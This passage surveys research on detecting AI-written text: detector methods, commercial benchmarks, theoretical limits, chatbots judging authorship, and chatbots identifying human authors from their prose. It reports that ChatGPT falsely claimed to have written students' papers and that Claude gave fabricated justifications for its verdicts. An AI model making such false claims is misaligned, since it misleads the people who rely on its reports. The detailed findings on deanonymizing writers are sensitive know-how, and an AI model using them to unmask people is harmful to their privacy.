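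DetectGPT, a method from 2023, uses what its developers call probability curvature. A program makes many slightly altered copies of the text, for example by replacing short phrases, and a language model calculates the probability of each copy:

score = log P(text) − average log P(altered copies)

AI text tends to be worded so that almost any change makes it less probable to a language model. Changes to human text are more likely to raise its probability, so the average across altered copies moves less. If an AI text has a log-probability of −1,000 and its altered copies average −1,030, its score is the difference, 30. A human text at −1,200 whose copies average −1,204 scores 4. Fast-DetectGPT saves time by sampling alternative tokens from a model instead of rewriting passages. *SPADE*, a detection study from November 2026, still used Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT for comparison.

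These methods work best when the analyst can run the model that wrote the text. The developers of most leading chatbots don't release their models, so the analyst has to use a different model.

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from examples which features separate human from AI writing. Developers can train a network on millions of texts of each kind, but Emi and Spero, who work for the detection company Pangram, found that adding more random examples stops helping fairly early, because most are so easy that the network soon gets nearly all of them right.

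Pangram's solution is hard-negative mining, which concentrates on the mistakes:

1. The developers train a first version on human texts and AI counterparts with closely matching content.
2. They run it on a pool of about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier, and pick out those that it wrongly flags as AI.
3. A language model writes an AI counterpart, or "synthetic mirror", for each of those documents. It might first write a title for an essay and then write a new essay with that title.
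4. The developers add both texts to the training data and train the network again.

Suppose the first version flags a human essay as AI because the essay is tidy and uses many connecting words. Its AI-written mirror covers the same subject and may be just as tidy, so the network has to learn some other difference to tell them apart. Repeating this process mostly reduces false positives, because the new human examples are the ones that looked most like AI.

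Classifiers can do worse on kinds of text that were not in their training data. When Emi and Spero left all e-mails out of the training data, Pangram flagged 0.8% of the e-mails in the Enron collection as AI-written. After they added most of that collection, it made no errors on the 1,000 e-mails they had held back. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) found a similar pattern in five classifiers they trained. All five had an AUROC of at least 0.994 on text like their training data but did worse on a different collection of texts.

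AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher AI score than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a detector is safe to use, since a few human texts with very high scores barely lower it. Hans and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how much AI text a detector catches at a fixed, very low false-positive rate. By that measure, *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li) found that several openly available detectors, including Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, did poorly on unfamiliar subjects and models.

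### Commercial detectors on ordinary AI text

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) is one of the larger independent tests of commercial AI detectors. The two University of Chicago economists collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage, with similar content and length but new wording.

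Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and an older open-source detector based on the language model RoBERTa. Every detector returned a score from 0 to 1. The table shows the results when a score of 0.5 or more counts as AI. The misses are given as ranges because they varied with the model that wrote the text.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed |
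|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

RoBERTa detected nearly all the AI text only because it labeled nearly every text as AI-written. It was trained on output from GPT-2, a 2019 model.

Originality.ai's miss rate depended heavily on the threshold. At 0.5, it missed 37.3% of Claude Opus 4's passages. When Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each genre, it missed at most 4.4% of that model's passages in any genre, with a false-positive rate of at most 2.2%. They chose the thresholds using the same passages they tested on, so the results at those thresholds somewhat overstate its accuracy. The best thresholds also varied widely by genre. Pangram's was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.000 for novels, so a score of 0.4 would count as AI-written for a review but not for a novel.

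The corpus may have made detection easier than it would be in a school. Half of the human passages came from novels published before 2000, and older fiction may be easy to distinguish from a 2025 chatbot's version of it. Among human passages of fewer than 50 words, false positives were most common in restaurant reviews, where Pangram wrongly flagged 2.5% as AI-written and GPTZero flagged 3.3%.

### When the AI imitates an author

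Most users who want a model to write in their style will give it some of their writing. In July 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, published a test that included this case. The test used 495 passages of about 500 words each by 99 well-known authors, all written before 2022 and divided equally among blogs, fiction and scientific writing.

Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) then wrote two passages for each author. For one, the model received five real passages by the author and wrote something new in the same style. For the other, it received only a basic prompt on the same topic, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog. This produced 297 passages of each kind.

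| Detector | Human passages flagged | Basic request, missed | Imitation, missed | Imitation of scientific writing, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 (0%) | 0 of 297 (0%) | 30 of 297 (10%) | 25 of 99 (25%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 (0%) | 2 of 297 (1%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 24 of 99 (24%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) | 53 of 297 (18%) | 29 of 99 (29%) |

A detector with no false positives in 495 passages could still have a true false positive rate above zero. Even if the passages were independent, a detector with a true rate of 0.6% would have about a 5% chance of producing no false positives. The uncertainty is larger because each author supplied five passages, so they weren't fully independent. The authors were also established writers, and the results may not carry over to students.

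When a detector labels a passage as human, that is much stronger evidence against a plain copy from a chatbot than against an imitation. Pangram labeled all of the human passages and 10% of the imitations as human, so a human passage was about ten times as likely as an imitation to get that label. In scientific writing, it was only about four times as likely. The ratio would be far higher for human passages compared with plain AI text, because Pangram caught all of the plain AI text.

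### The University of Florida study

Seth Layton, Patrick Traynor and two colleagues at the University of Florida reached a much harsher verdict in May 2026. They collected about 6,000 papers, all those submitted to leading computer-security conferences before ChatGPT existed. They then had language models write versions of the same papers and ran both sets through the five most popular commercial detectors (University of Florida, *Watching the detectors*, 2026).

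In a study presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, five detectors had false-positive rates ranging from 0.05% to 68.6% and false-negative rates from 0.3% to 99.6%. Two of them did well at first but became much less reliable after the researchers slightly changed how the AI models worded their texts. The researchers concluded that the detectors were "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts."

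The results for the two good detectors are consistent with what Jabarian and Imas, and Epoch AI, found on unaltered text. The Florida researchers applied a stricter standard. Because a detector's result may end someone's career, they wanted error rates to stay low even after an easy attempt at evasion.

### Why the verdicts differ

Some of the disagreement about AI detectors comes from treating them as one technology. In the Florida study, the worst product was useless, while the best worked well on unaltered text.

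Even results for one product can vary widely. Originality.ai flagged 9.2% of human texts as AI-written in Emi and Spero's 2024 test, 0.1% in Jabarian and Imas's 2025 test and 4% in Epoch AI's 2026 test. Emi and Spero work for a competitor, but that can't explain the gap between the two later tests. Fiction accounted for 16 of the 19 false positives in Epoch AI's test, although Jabarian and Imas had found few in the novels they tested. The product, the texts and the threshold all changed from one test to the next, so the figures don't show which change mattered most. Companies can also update a detector without notice, so a published error rate may describe a version that no longer exists.

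Error rates depend on which labels count as a detection, as well as on the threshold. Pangram and GPTZero can call a text "mixed", meaning partly human and partly AI. Epoch AI counted a mixed label on an imitation as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's misses from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%, but it can also cause more honest writers to be wrongly flagged. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) examined university applications from before ChatGPT and found very few false positives when only an "AI" label counted. Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when mixed labels also counted. GPTZero's rose about tenfold when both mixed labels and less confident results counted.

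Testers need texts that were certainly written by humans, so they prefer old ones. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 14.9% of academic texts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Not all of these were necessarily false positives, because some of the writers had probably used AI. But if people's own style has moved closer to that of chatbots, the flagged texts might also include false positives that tests on older writing would miss. Detection may also be harder on social media than on essays. *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems* (Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues, 2026) used the dates of posts and found considerable numbers of false positives. An average error rate can also hide differences between groups of writers.

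Miss rates depend most on whether the AI text has been altered. When Jabarian and Imas put their AI passages through a commercial rewriting program, GPTZero missed about half or more of them in most genres. Originality.ai missed about 5% of the longer passages and up to 21% of the shorter ones, while Pangram's miss rate stayed low. Pangram's developers had prepared for such programs, and their paper *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) describes training a detector on rewritten AI text as well. The Florida result suggests that this training doesn't guarantee success against other kinds of alteration.

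*Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) shows how alteration may have this effect. It measured distances between texts in the same general way as LUAR, where a larger number means the texts are less alike. In a collection of ordinary texts, the average distance was 1.60 between AI and human texts and 0.47 between human texts. In a collection that included altered texts, the average distance between AI and human texts was 0.79, slightly less than the 0.87 between human texts. The collections also differed in other ways, so alteration may not explain the whole change.

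### A limit on every detector

Better detectors might reduce these errors, but only up to a limit. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derived this limit in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, and it depends only on how much human and AI writing overlap.

Imagine a list of every possible essay, with the probability that a human source would produce it and the probability that an AI source would. The total variation distance, or TV, is half the sum of the differences:

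TV = ½ × Σ |P_human(x) − P_AI(x)|

TV is 0 if the two sources produce every essay with the same probability, and 1 if no essay could come from both. At values in between, some essays could have come from either source, and a detector that sees only the text will sometimes be wrong about them. Schnell explains in *Who Wrote This?* (2026) that no improvement to the detector can recover information that the text doesn't contain.

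TV also limits how far a detector's hit rate, the share of AI texts it flags, can exceed its false-positive rate:

hit rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV

A hit rate can't exceed 100% either. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the hit rate against the false-positive rate, so adding up the highest hit rates allowed at every false-positive rate gives the bound:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

With TV = 0.2, this is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. With TV = 0.5, it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. The limits look stricter for a school that tolerates only 1% false positives:

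| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible hit rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

At TV = 0.5, the best possible detector ranks texts fairly well but still misses about half of the AI essays at that setting.

The theorem is sound, but the prediction Sadasivan and colleagues drew from it also assumes that TV shrinks as models improve. They couldn't measure TV for real essays because there are too many possible texts. They showed that TV fell as models got larger in an artificial language, and in a simplified comparison of four sizes of GPT-2 that sorted all tokens into five groups. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) makes the same assumption when it calls detection a "transient phenomenon" that will end once models reproduce human writing closely enough.

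More capable chatbots may not write more like humans. GPT-2 learned only to continue human text, whereas companies train their chatbots further to be helpful and to answer in a particular way, so a more capable chatbot could keep a recognizable style. A developer could also add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that would keep the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text high.

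### Longer and repeated samples

A few weeks after Sadasivan and colleagues published their paper, other researchers at the University of Maryland replied with *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023). They accept the bound but point out that total variation (TV) grows with the amount of text, so two sources that are hard to tell apart from one sentence may be easy to tell apart from a hundred.

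Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of an AI's sentences and 40% of human sentences. For a single sentence, the total variation distance is only 0.2, and a detector that relies on this phrase will be wrong 40% of the time. If the detector instead flags a text when more than half of its sentences contain the phrase, and the sentences are independent, it will be wrong about 15% of the time with 25 sentences, which the student's 400-word essay might have, and about 2% of the time with 101.

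Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text approaches 1 exponentially fast as independent samples accumulate, unless it starts at zero. The number of samples needed for reliable detection grows roughly with 1/TV², so halving the initial distance requires about four times as much text. In one of their experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two texts from the same source instead of one.

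Sentences in an essay aren't independent, since they share a subject and a writer. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their proof to dependent samples and show that dependence raises the number required but doesn't make detection impossible. Repeated samples help only if they all come from the same source. If a student writes three essays and has a model write the fourth, the average across the four would be misleading.

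A harder objection is Schnell's observation that human writing has no single distribution. A novelist, a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language all write differently. If the student in the example above used the phrase in 60% of sentences, like the AI, the detector would wrongly flag the student about 85% of the time with 25 sentences and about 98% with 101, so more text would make the error more likely. Longer samples reduce errors caused by chance, but they can't correct a detector based on wrong assumptions about how a particular person writes.

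### The bound beside the 2026 results

Rearranging the inequality for hit rates makes it possible to estimate a minimum for TV from a detector's results:

TV ≥ hit rate − false-positive rate

In Epoch AI's test, Pangram caught all of the plainly requested AI text and flagged no human text, so the total variation distance (TV) between the two must have been close to 1. TV was at least about 0.90 for the imitations and at least about 0.75 for imitations of scientific writing. A TV of 0.75 still allows an AUROC of up to 0.97. These are estimates from samples, and the true distances could be higher because a better detector might have caught more.

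Sadasivan and colleagues gave a hit rate above 90% with under 1% false positives as an example of what reliable plagiarism detection would need, which requires a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.89. Three years later, Pangram easily exceeded that standard on plain AI text of about 500 words and came very close even on the imitations.

The bound was therefore not what limited detectors on ordinary AI essays in mid-2026. It could still become important for particular ways of producing text, because each has its own distance from human writing. Pangram missed a tenth of the imitations written from five samples of an author's work, and nearly half (16 of 33) of Gemini's imitations of scientific writing. The test can't show whether those passages were indistinguishable from human writing or whether Pangram hadn't learned the difference.

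## Asking the chatbot itself who wrote a text

The tutoring chatbot could judge the student's 400-word essay itself instead of sending it to a detector, or a teacher could paste the essay into ChatGPT or Claude and ask who wrote it. In 2023 the answers were nearly useless. By late 2026 the best chatbots could tell AI prose from human prose about as well as Pangram. They could also sometimes name the person who wrote a text, but only people whose writing had probably appeared in their training data, which rules out most students.

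### Early failures

In 2023, an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce asked ChatGPT whether it had written students' work. ChatGPT said it had written several of the papers, and the instructor gave those students zeroes. The blogger n8programs recounts the case in *AI Has an Eye for AI* (2026), drawing on a Washington Post report. An assistant professor at the University of San Francisco recommended the same method to colleagues but later wrote a blog post about how many false positives it had produced.

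Asking a chatbot "Did you write this?" assumes that it remembers its earlier output. Writing an essay doesn't change a model's parameters, and the model's context normally holds only the current conversation. So if ChatGPT had written a student's essay an hour earlier in another chat, it would have no record of doing so and could only judge the wording, as any other reader would.

In mid-2025, chatbots were still poor at telling from wording whether AI had written a text. Burger, Talley and Trotter (2025), in *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?*, gave three chatbots 25 human-written passages on computing from textbooks, research papers and classroom materials, all written before 2020. GPT-4 Turbo labelled 22 of them as AI-written, Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 8 and Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 7. GPT-4 Turbo reported 85% to 95% confidence in its 22 errors and 95% in its three correct answers, so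 its confidence barely helped identify the errors. All three chatbots easily recognized ordinary AI text, but so would any chatbot that labels nearly everything AI-written. The sample was small, and orderly technical explanations may look more like AI output than other human writing does.

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could recognize their own writing. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then judged whether each text was its own. Since each model had written only a tenth of the texts, always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time. The models' average accuracy was 82.1% on the shorter texts and 72.3% on the longer ones.

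The models did no better when they had to pick the writer from a list of all ten. They were right about one time in ten, the same as guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts.

In their written reasoning, several models associated good writing with GPT and Claude. GPT-5 once ruled out GPT-5 as the writer, reasoning that OpenAI hadn't released it yet. That mistake is understandable because developers collect most of a model's training data before the model exists, so the data contains a lot of text by its predecessors and almost none of its own.

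### Why later models do better

If earlier models struggled because they had seen little AI text, models trained on a web full of it should do better. n8programs tested this in June 2026 with 50 human passages and 50 AI passages from a Pangram dataset. The models had to answer in one word, with reasoning turned off where the settings allowed it. GPT-4 was right 52% of the time, no better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, all from spring 2025, scored between 62% and 71%. By early 2026, the newest GPT and Claude models scored above 90%.

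Greater general ability could also explain the rise, so n8programs gave the models labelled examples before each question. Four human and four AI passages raised GPT-4's score from 52% to 85%. The model had been capable of telling the two kinds of text apart, but hadn't learned what AI text looked like. The newest models gained much less from examples, presumably because their training data already included plenty of AI text.

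n8programs still advised against using chatbots as detectors. On a set of passages chosen because they had fooled another model twice, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 4.59% of the human ones. That rate would be lower on ordinary passages, but a teacher can't tell in advance which students write like the difficult ones. Pangram paid for the models used in the test, and its chief executive suggested the idea. n8programs recommends Pangram as the more reliable choice.

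### One prompt, 72 models

The largest test came in December 2026 from Desai and colleagues. They combined 24 public datasets of student essays, peer reviews, news, fiction, academic writing and web text. After they removed unclear cases and texts for which some models gave no answer, 36,427 documents remained. Ten models judged all of them, and 72 models, released between July 2024 and November 2026, judged a sample of 860.

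Every model received the same zero-shot prompt, meaning instructions without any solved examples, and had no web access or other tools. The prompt required the model to work in a fixed order:

1. List the main features of the text, with a quotation for each and a note on whether it points to a human or an AI.
2. Weigh the evidence and name the deciding factor.
3. Estimate how much of the prose an AI produced, from 0 to 1, and do the same for the ideas.

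Desai and colleagues counted the prose as AI-written if the estimate was 0.5 or higher. They averaged the accuracy over the four combinations of human and AI prose and ideas, equally weighted, so a model that labelled all prose as human would score 50%. GPT-4o (August 2024) scored 55%, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) scored 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) scored 94%. Most of Fable's errors were on human texts that an AI had rewritten or polished.

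Desai and colleagues didn't run Fable on the full collection because of the cost. The table shows the full-collection results for Pangram and some of the other models. The human texts are the 9,687 English documents that Desai and colleagues were confident people had written. In the AI texts, both the ideas and the prose came from AI.

| Model | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|
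| Pangram 4.1 | 0.00% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.01% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.09% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.10% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.10% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.15% | 6.6% |

Gemini 4 Carbon's rate amounts to one false positive, and Opus 5.5's to about ten. Differences this small don't establish a ranking, as Desai and colleagues point out. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap open model, flagged about 208 human texts, which is a real difference. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, another cheap model, did worse still, labelling 18% of the fully human documents as AI prose, although that figure includes some non-English documents that may have been machine-translated. A school whose tutoring chatbot runs on a cheap model can't assume that the chatbot judges who wrote an essay as well as Gemini 4 Carbon does.

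Because the datasets were public, the models might have seen some of the documents in training. To check whether this mattered, Desai and colleagues tested the models on 200 stories published or generated after their training data ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction, so memorization can't explain much of the result. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, had avoided the problem by using private writing samples in *Has the Bitter Lesson Come for AI Detectors?*, a test published on 30 September 2026. According to Desai and colleagues, that test also found Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra competitive with commercial detectors.

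### How far the low false-positive rates reach

The rates were higher on recent news. Desai and colleagues collected 1,000 articles published after the release of every model they tested. Pangram labelled 812 of the articles as human. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of those 812 as AI-written, about 50 times its rate on the main collection, and other leading models flagged up to 5%.

Nobody knows how many of these were false positives, as with the recent academic texts that Pangram and GPTZero flagged. A journalist may have used a new model whose style Pangram missed and Carbon caught. The test can't show whether this happened because it uses one detector's results to check another's. The student's essay is recent writing, so 0.5% may be a better guide to it than 0.01%, but neither figure comes from students writing in 2026. The essay is also about half as long as the documents in the main collection,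 which averaged 751 words.

Bradley Emi, a co-author of the study, works for Pangram, which gave the project free credits. This is unlikely to have inflated the main finding, since Pangram has little to gain from evidence that a general chatbot can match its product. GPT-6.1 Sol was also cheaper at standard prices, at $27 per 1,000 documents compared with $376 for Pangram. The connection matters more for the news articles, where the study uses Pangram's results as the reference.

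### Recognizing a developer's style

Models have also improved at identifying which company's model wrote a text, though not at identifying themselves. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 developers write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 20% of the texts by the other eight developers' models.

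Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 rarely named the exact model that wrote a text. Opus 5.5 named it for about half of the texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts by the 24 models released in 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 got one right out of 1,792. Both usually named an older model from the same developer, which is consistent with models learning to recognize styles from their training data.

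Chatbots therefore still can't give the Texas instructor a good answer. A chatbot can often identify a text as the work of some Claude or GPT model, but not as its own, let alone as something it wrote for a particular student. It can also name the wrong developer. Three of the models attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's output, which would give Kimi a similar style.

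### Naming a human author from memory

In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished column into Claude Opus 4.7 and asked who had written it. Claude named Piper. ChatGPT named Matt Yglesias and Gemini named Scott Alexander, who also write about politics and ideas. As Piper reports in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, Claude gave the same answer on a friend's computer and through the API, the interface that programs use, so it wasn't reading the name from Piper's account.

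A political column limits the likely authors, so Piper tried other kinds of writing. Claude also named Piper as the author of a school progress report, a film review and a 15-year-old college application essay. It needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel to identify Piper. Piper has published a great deal online, and Claude didn't identify any of the friends who haven't. For one friend's chat messages, it named two other members of the same chat group, one of them Piper. People who talk to each other a lot may pick up the same writing habits.

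Desai and colleagues measured this ability on 18,677 texts whose authors the models couldn't have memorized. Most of these were peer reviews, 15,136 in total, written by 3,342 people for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The conference never published the reviews or revealed who wrote each one. Each model had to name a review's author from that review alone, with no list of candidates and no web access. Fable 5.2 was right for 55% of the reviews, Opus 5.5 for 49%, Gemini 4 Argon for 38%, GPT-6.1 Sol for 22% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%.

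The earlier *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) gave models more help, using web search and pools of candidates to match people's accounts across platforms. Candidates also made the task easier in Desai and colleagues' test, where giving Fable the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers raised its accuracy on 2,000 reviews from 55% to 76%. Accuracy couldn't have exceeded 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

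The models rely partly on content. Opus 5.5 read 34 new research papers in three forms and had to name a researcher each time. Given five topic keywords, it named an author correctly for 12% of the papers. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% with the full text. Another experiment suggests that style matters too. When Desai and colleagues had an AI reword a set of private reviews while keeping the content, the accuracy of Opus 5.5 and Argon fell from about 41% to about 15%.

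### Who the models can name

The best predictor of success was how familiar the model was with the writer. Desai and colleagues measured familiarity by giving the model only a name and asking for a rating from 0 to 3. Fable identified who wrote 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and none of those by people it rated 0. On the discussion site Reddit, the rating predicted success better than the number of posts a person had written there.

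The amount a person had written publicly still made a large difference. Fable identified the username behind 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts and comments in the same Reddit forum over the previous year. It identified 13% for people with 1 to 50 and 2% for people with none.

Longer texts helped too. Fable named the author of 4 of 29 stories under 500 words and 13 of 30 over 4,000 words. Piper's 125 words were enough because Claude had so much other writing by Piper to draw on.

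More reasoning helped Fable mainly with people it was slightly familiar with. The table shows how its accuracy on 442 Reddit comments changed with the amount of reasoning it did before answering, which users can set.

| Fable's familiarity with the account | Low effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0% | 8% |
| A little familiar | 8% | 38% |
| Moderately familiar | 70% | 85% |
| Very familiar | 88% | 89% |

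Only 19 accounts fell into the "a little familiar" group, so the size of that gain is uncertain. The pattern resembles the recall of rare facts, where models also benefit from reasoning. It suggests that training had left some trace of these writers in the model that it didn't use when answering quickly. For accounts that the model rated unfamiliar, even maximum effort helped little.

Fable's stated confidence was far more informative than GPT-4 Turbo's had been in 2025. On the public texts, Fable gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those answers were right. It gave a wrong name with a confidence of 80% or more in only 0.3% of all its answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the least accurate of the five models and stated the highest average confidence, so a figure that is useful from one model may be meaningless from another. These results are for naming the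 person who wrote a text, and they don't show that a stated 90% is equally reliable when the question is whether an AI wrote it.

Another check is to ask the same question several times. If the chatbot's answer keeps changing, it's probably guessing. Fable judged a set of Reddit comments five times and gave the same name every time for only a third of them. It was wrong all five times for 63% of the comments, often with a different name each time.

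### What this means for an ordinary user

If the teacher asks Claude Fable 5.2 who wrote the student's essay, and the student has published nothing, Fable will almost certainly not name the student, whether or not the student wrote it. In authorship verification terms, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so Fable's failure to name the student is almost no evidence that someone else wrote the essay.

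The answer could also mislead the teacher. Desai and colleagues' prompt required a best guess even when the model was unsure, and a teacher's question may have the same effect. Fable might then name a blogger who writes a little like the student, just as Opus 4.7 attributed Piper's friend's messages to Piper. A wrong name with low confidence is the normal result for an unknown writer, so it isn't a sign that the student copied from the blogger.

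The situation is different for a user who has published a lot. If Fable recognizes such a person's writing 76% of the time, as it did with the most familiar ICML reviewers, it fails to name them for 24% of the texts they wrote and would fail for nearly all texts someone else wrote. A failure is therefore about four times as likely if the text isn't the user's (roughly 1 ÷ 0.24), which makes it moderate evidence that someone else wrote the text. A confident match is much stronger evidence that the user wrote it.

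Even a match doesn't rule out AI use, because a model that can recognize a writer may also be able to imitate them. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and a forum, and had it write two comments in that person's style. They then had a separate run of Opus 5.5 name the author. Opus attributed at least one imitation to the person being imitated for 74 (45%) of the 166 accounts that it was familiar with and had identified from real comments. It did so for none of the 149 accounts that it was unfamiliar with and hadn't identified. Opus was judging its own imitations, so people who know the writer might not be fooled.

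Some chatbots will decline to name an author, partly to protect privacy. When Desai and colleagues used Fable through Claude Code, it gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with only 14 through the API.

For most users, then, the chatbot can judge whether the essay reads like AI text in general and compare it with the student's other writing, if it has any. Desai and colleagues didn't test how well chatbots make that comparison, because they gave their models no writing samples. The comparison is ordinary authorship verification, with the chatbot in place of a program such as LambdaG. If the student's only other writing is a handful of chat messages, the chatbot has very little to compare the essay with.

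### Whether the explanations are the real reasons

Chatbots can explain their verdicts in plain language, whereas most detectors return only a score. A teacher may find a list of quoted phrases more convincing than a number, but even an accurate list may not show what led the model to its answer.

Piper called many of the explanations in the April test "absolute nonsense". Claude justified one correct answer by claiming that effective altruists, whose movement is associated with Piper, famously love the film under review. Piper was not aware that they do. In The Argument, Piper suggests that the models respond to small habits of style they can't describe, then make up a reason that sounds like detective work.

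Later explanations contain fewer false statements. Desai and colleagues extracted factual claims from four models' explanations of 2,000 ICML reviews and had Gemini 4 Argon check them with Google Search. Gemini found support for 95.9% of the 5,414 claims it assessed. The models' explanations of AI text also largely cited the same evidence, such as hedged assertions, and this evidence matched what other researchers have found. The models agreed less on which piece of evidence had decided the verdict.

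A model generates text from everything that precedes it, so its reasons can influence its verdict only if it writes them first. Desai and colleagues' prompt put the reasons first. Compared with a bare question, this and other changes to the prompt raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy on about 5,500 documents from 85% to 97% for ideas, but only from 88.3% to 89.8% for prose. The models that n8programs tested also did well with one-word answers. Models seem to need little written reasoning, at least for judging prose.

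In 9.5% of its explanations of fully human texts, Opus 5.5 cited a date as a sign that the text was older than language models. When it used the same argument about human texts that an AI had rewritten, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80.3% to 35.4%. The dates appeared to be misleading it. Desai and colleagues tested this directly by changing every year to 2026 in 190 documents that contained dates. Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each changed at most four of their 190 verdicts on the prose, no more than when they judged the same documents again.

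So the dates probably decided few of those verdicts. Opus may have cited a date mostly when other features already made the text look human, including when those features were misleading. The test covered only one kind of reason, and other kinds may affect its verdicts more.

A teacher can run a small version of this test. For example, if the chatbot says a student's essay is AI-written because its claims are hedged, the teacher can check that the hedges are there, remove them and ask again in a new chat. If the verdict stays the same, the hedges weren't needed to produce it, and the student shouldn't have to justify them.

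## Judging short messages in a live conversation

Desai et al. and Epoch AI tested documents of several hundred words, whereas a typical message to the *EduWild* chatbots had nine words. Live conversations also differ from these tests because a chatbot that compares a new essay with earlier chat messages is comparing two registers, the user may not have written those messages, and the chatbot's own replies may be changing how the user writes.

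### Too few words

Most stylometry counts how often a writer's habits appear, and a chat message is too short for most of them to appear at all. The table shows how often "but" would turn up in samples of different lengths if a student used it 6 times per 1,000 words and each word were an independent draw. The last column gives the projected accuracy of authorship verification, starting from LambdaG's 95.5% on chat logs of about 750 tokens.

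| Sample | Words | Expected uses of "but" | Chance of no "but" | Projected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chat message | 9 | 0.05 | 95% | 57% |
| Seven chat messages | 63 | 0.4 | 68% | 69% |
| The student's essay | 400 | 2.4 | 9% | 89% |
| A longer document | 750 | 4.5 | 1% | 95.5% |

The projection assumes that every token adds the same average amount of independent evidence. Total evidence then grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number. A 63-word sample is about a twelfth as long as a 750-word one, so its evidence is about 3.5 times (√12) weaker relative to random variation. These figures are rough because real tokens aren't independent. They are also optimistic for the tutoring example, because they assume plenty of known writing, and the known writing in that example is the short text.

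Other tutoring conversations aren't much longer. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 450 conversations in which paid adults worked through maths problems with an AI tutor. The adults' messages averaged 15.5 words and the conversations averaged 7.8 turns, so a typical conversation contained about 120 words from the user.

Researchers often exclude very short messages or join them together. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) ran Pangram only on user messages of 50 to 200 tokens, to give it enough text for a reliable result. Fifty tokens is roughly 40 words, more than four times the *EduWild* median. *CROSSNEWS* (Ma, Le and colleagues, 2025) joined tweets until each sample had at least 500 characters, or about 90 words, because accuracy depends strongly on length.

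A chatbot could combine messages too, but this works only if one person wrote them all. If a student types nine messages of nine words each and copies one 20-word answer from a model, the student wrote 80% of the combined text, and a detector may well classify all of it as human. Judging each message separately avoids this problem but creates more chances for error. With a false-positive rate of 1% per message and independent errors, a student who sends 50 messages has about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm.

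### From chat to essay

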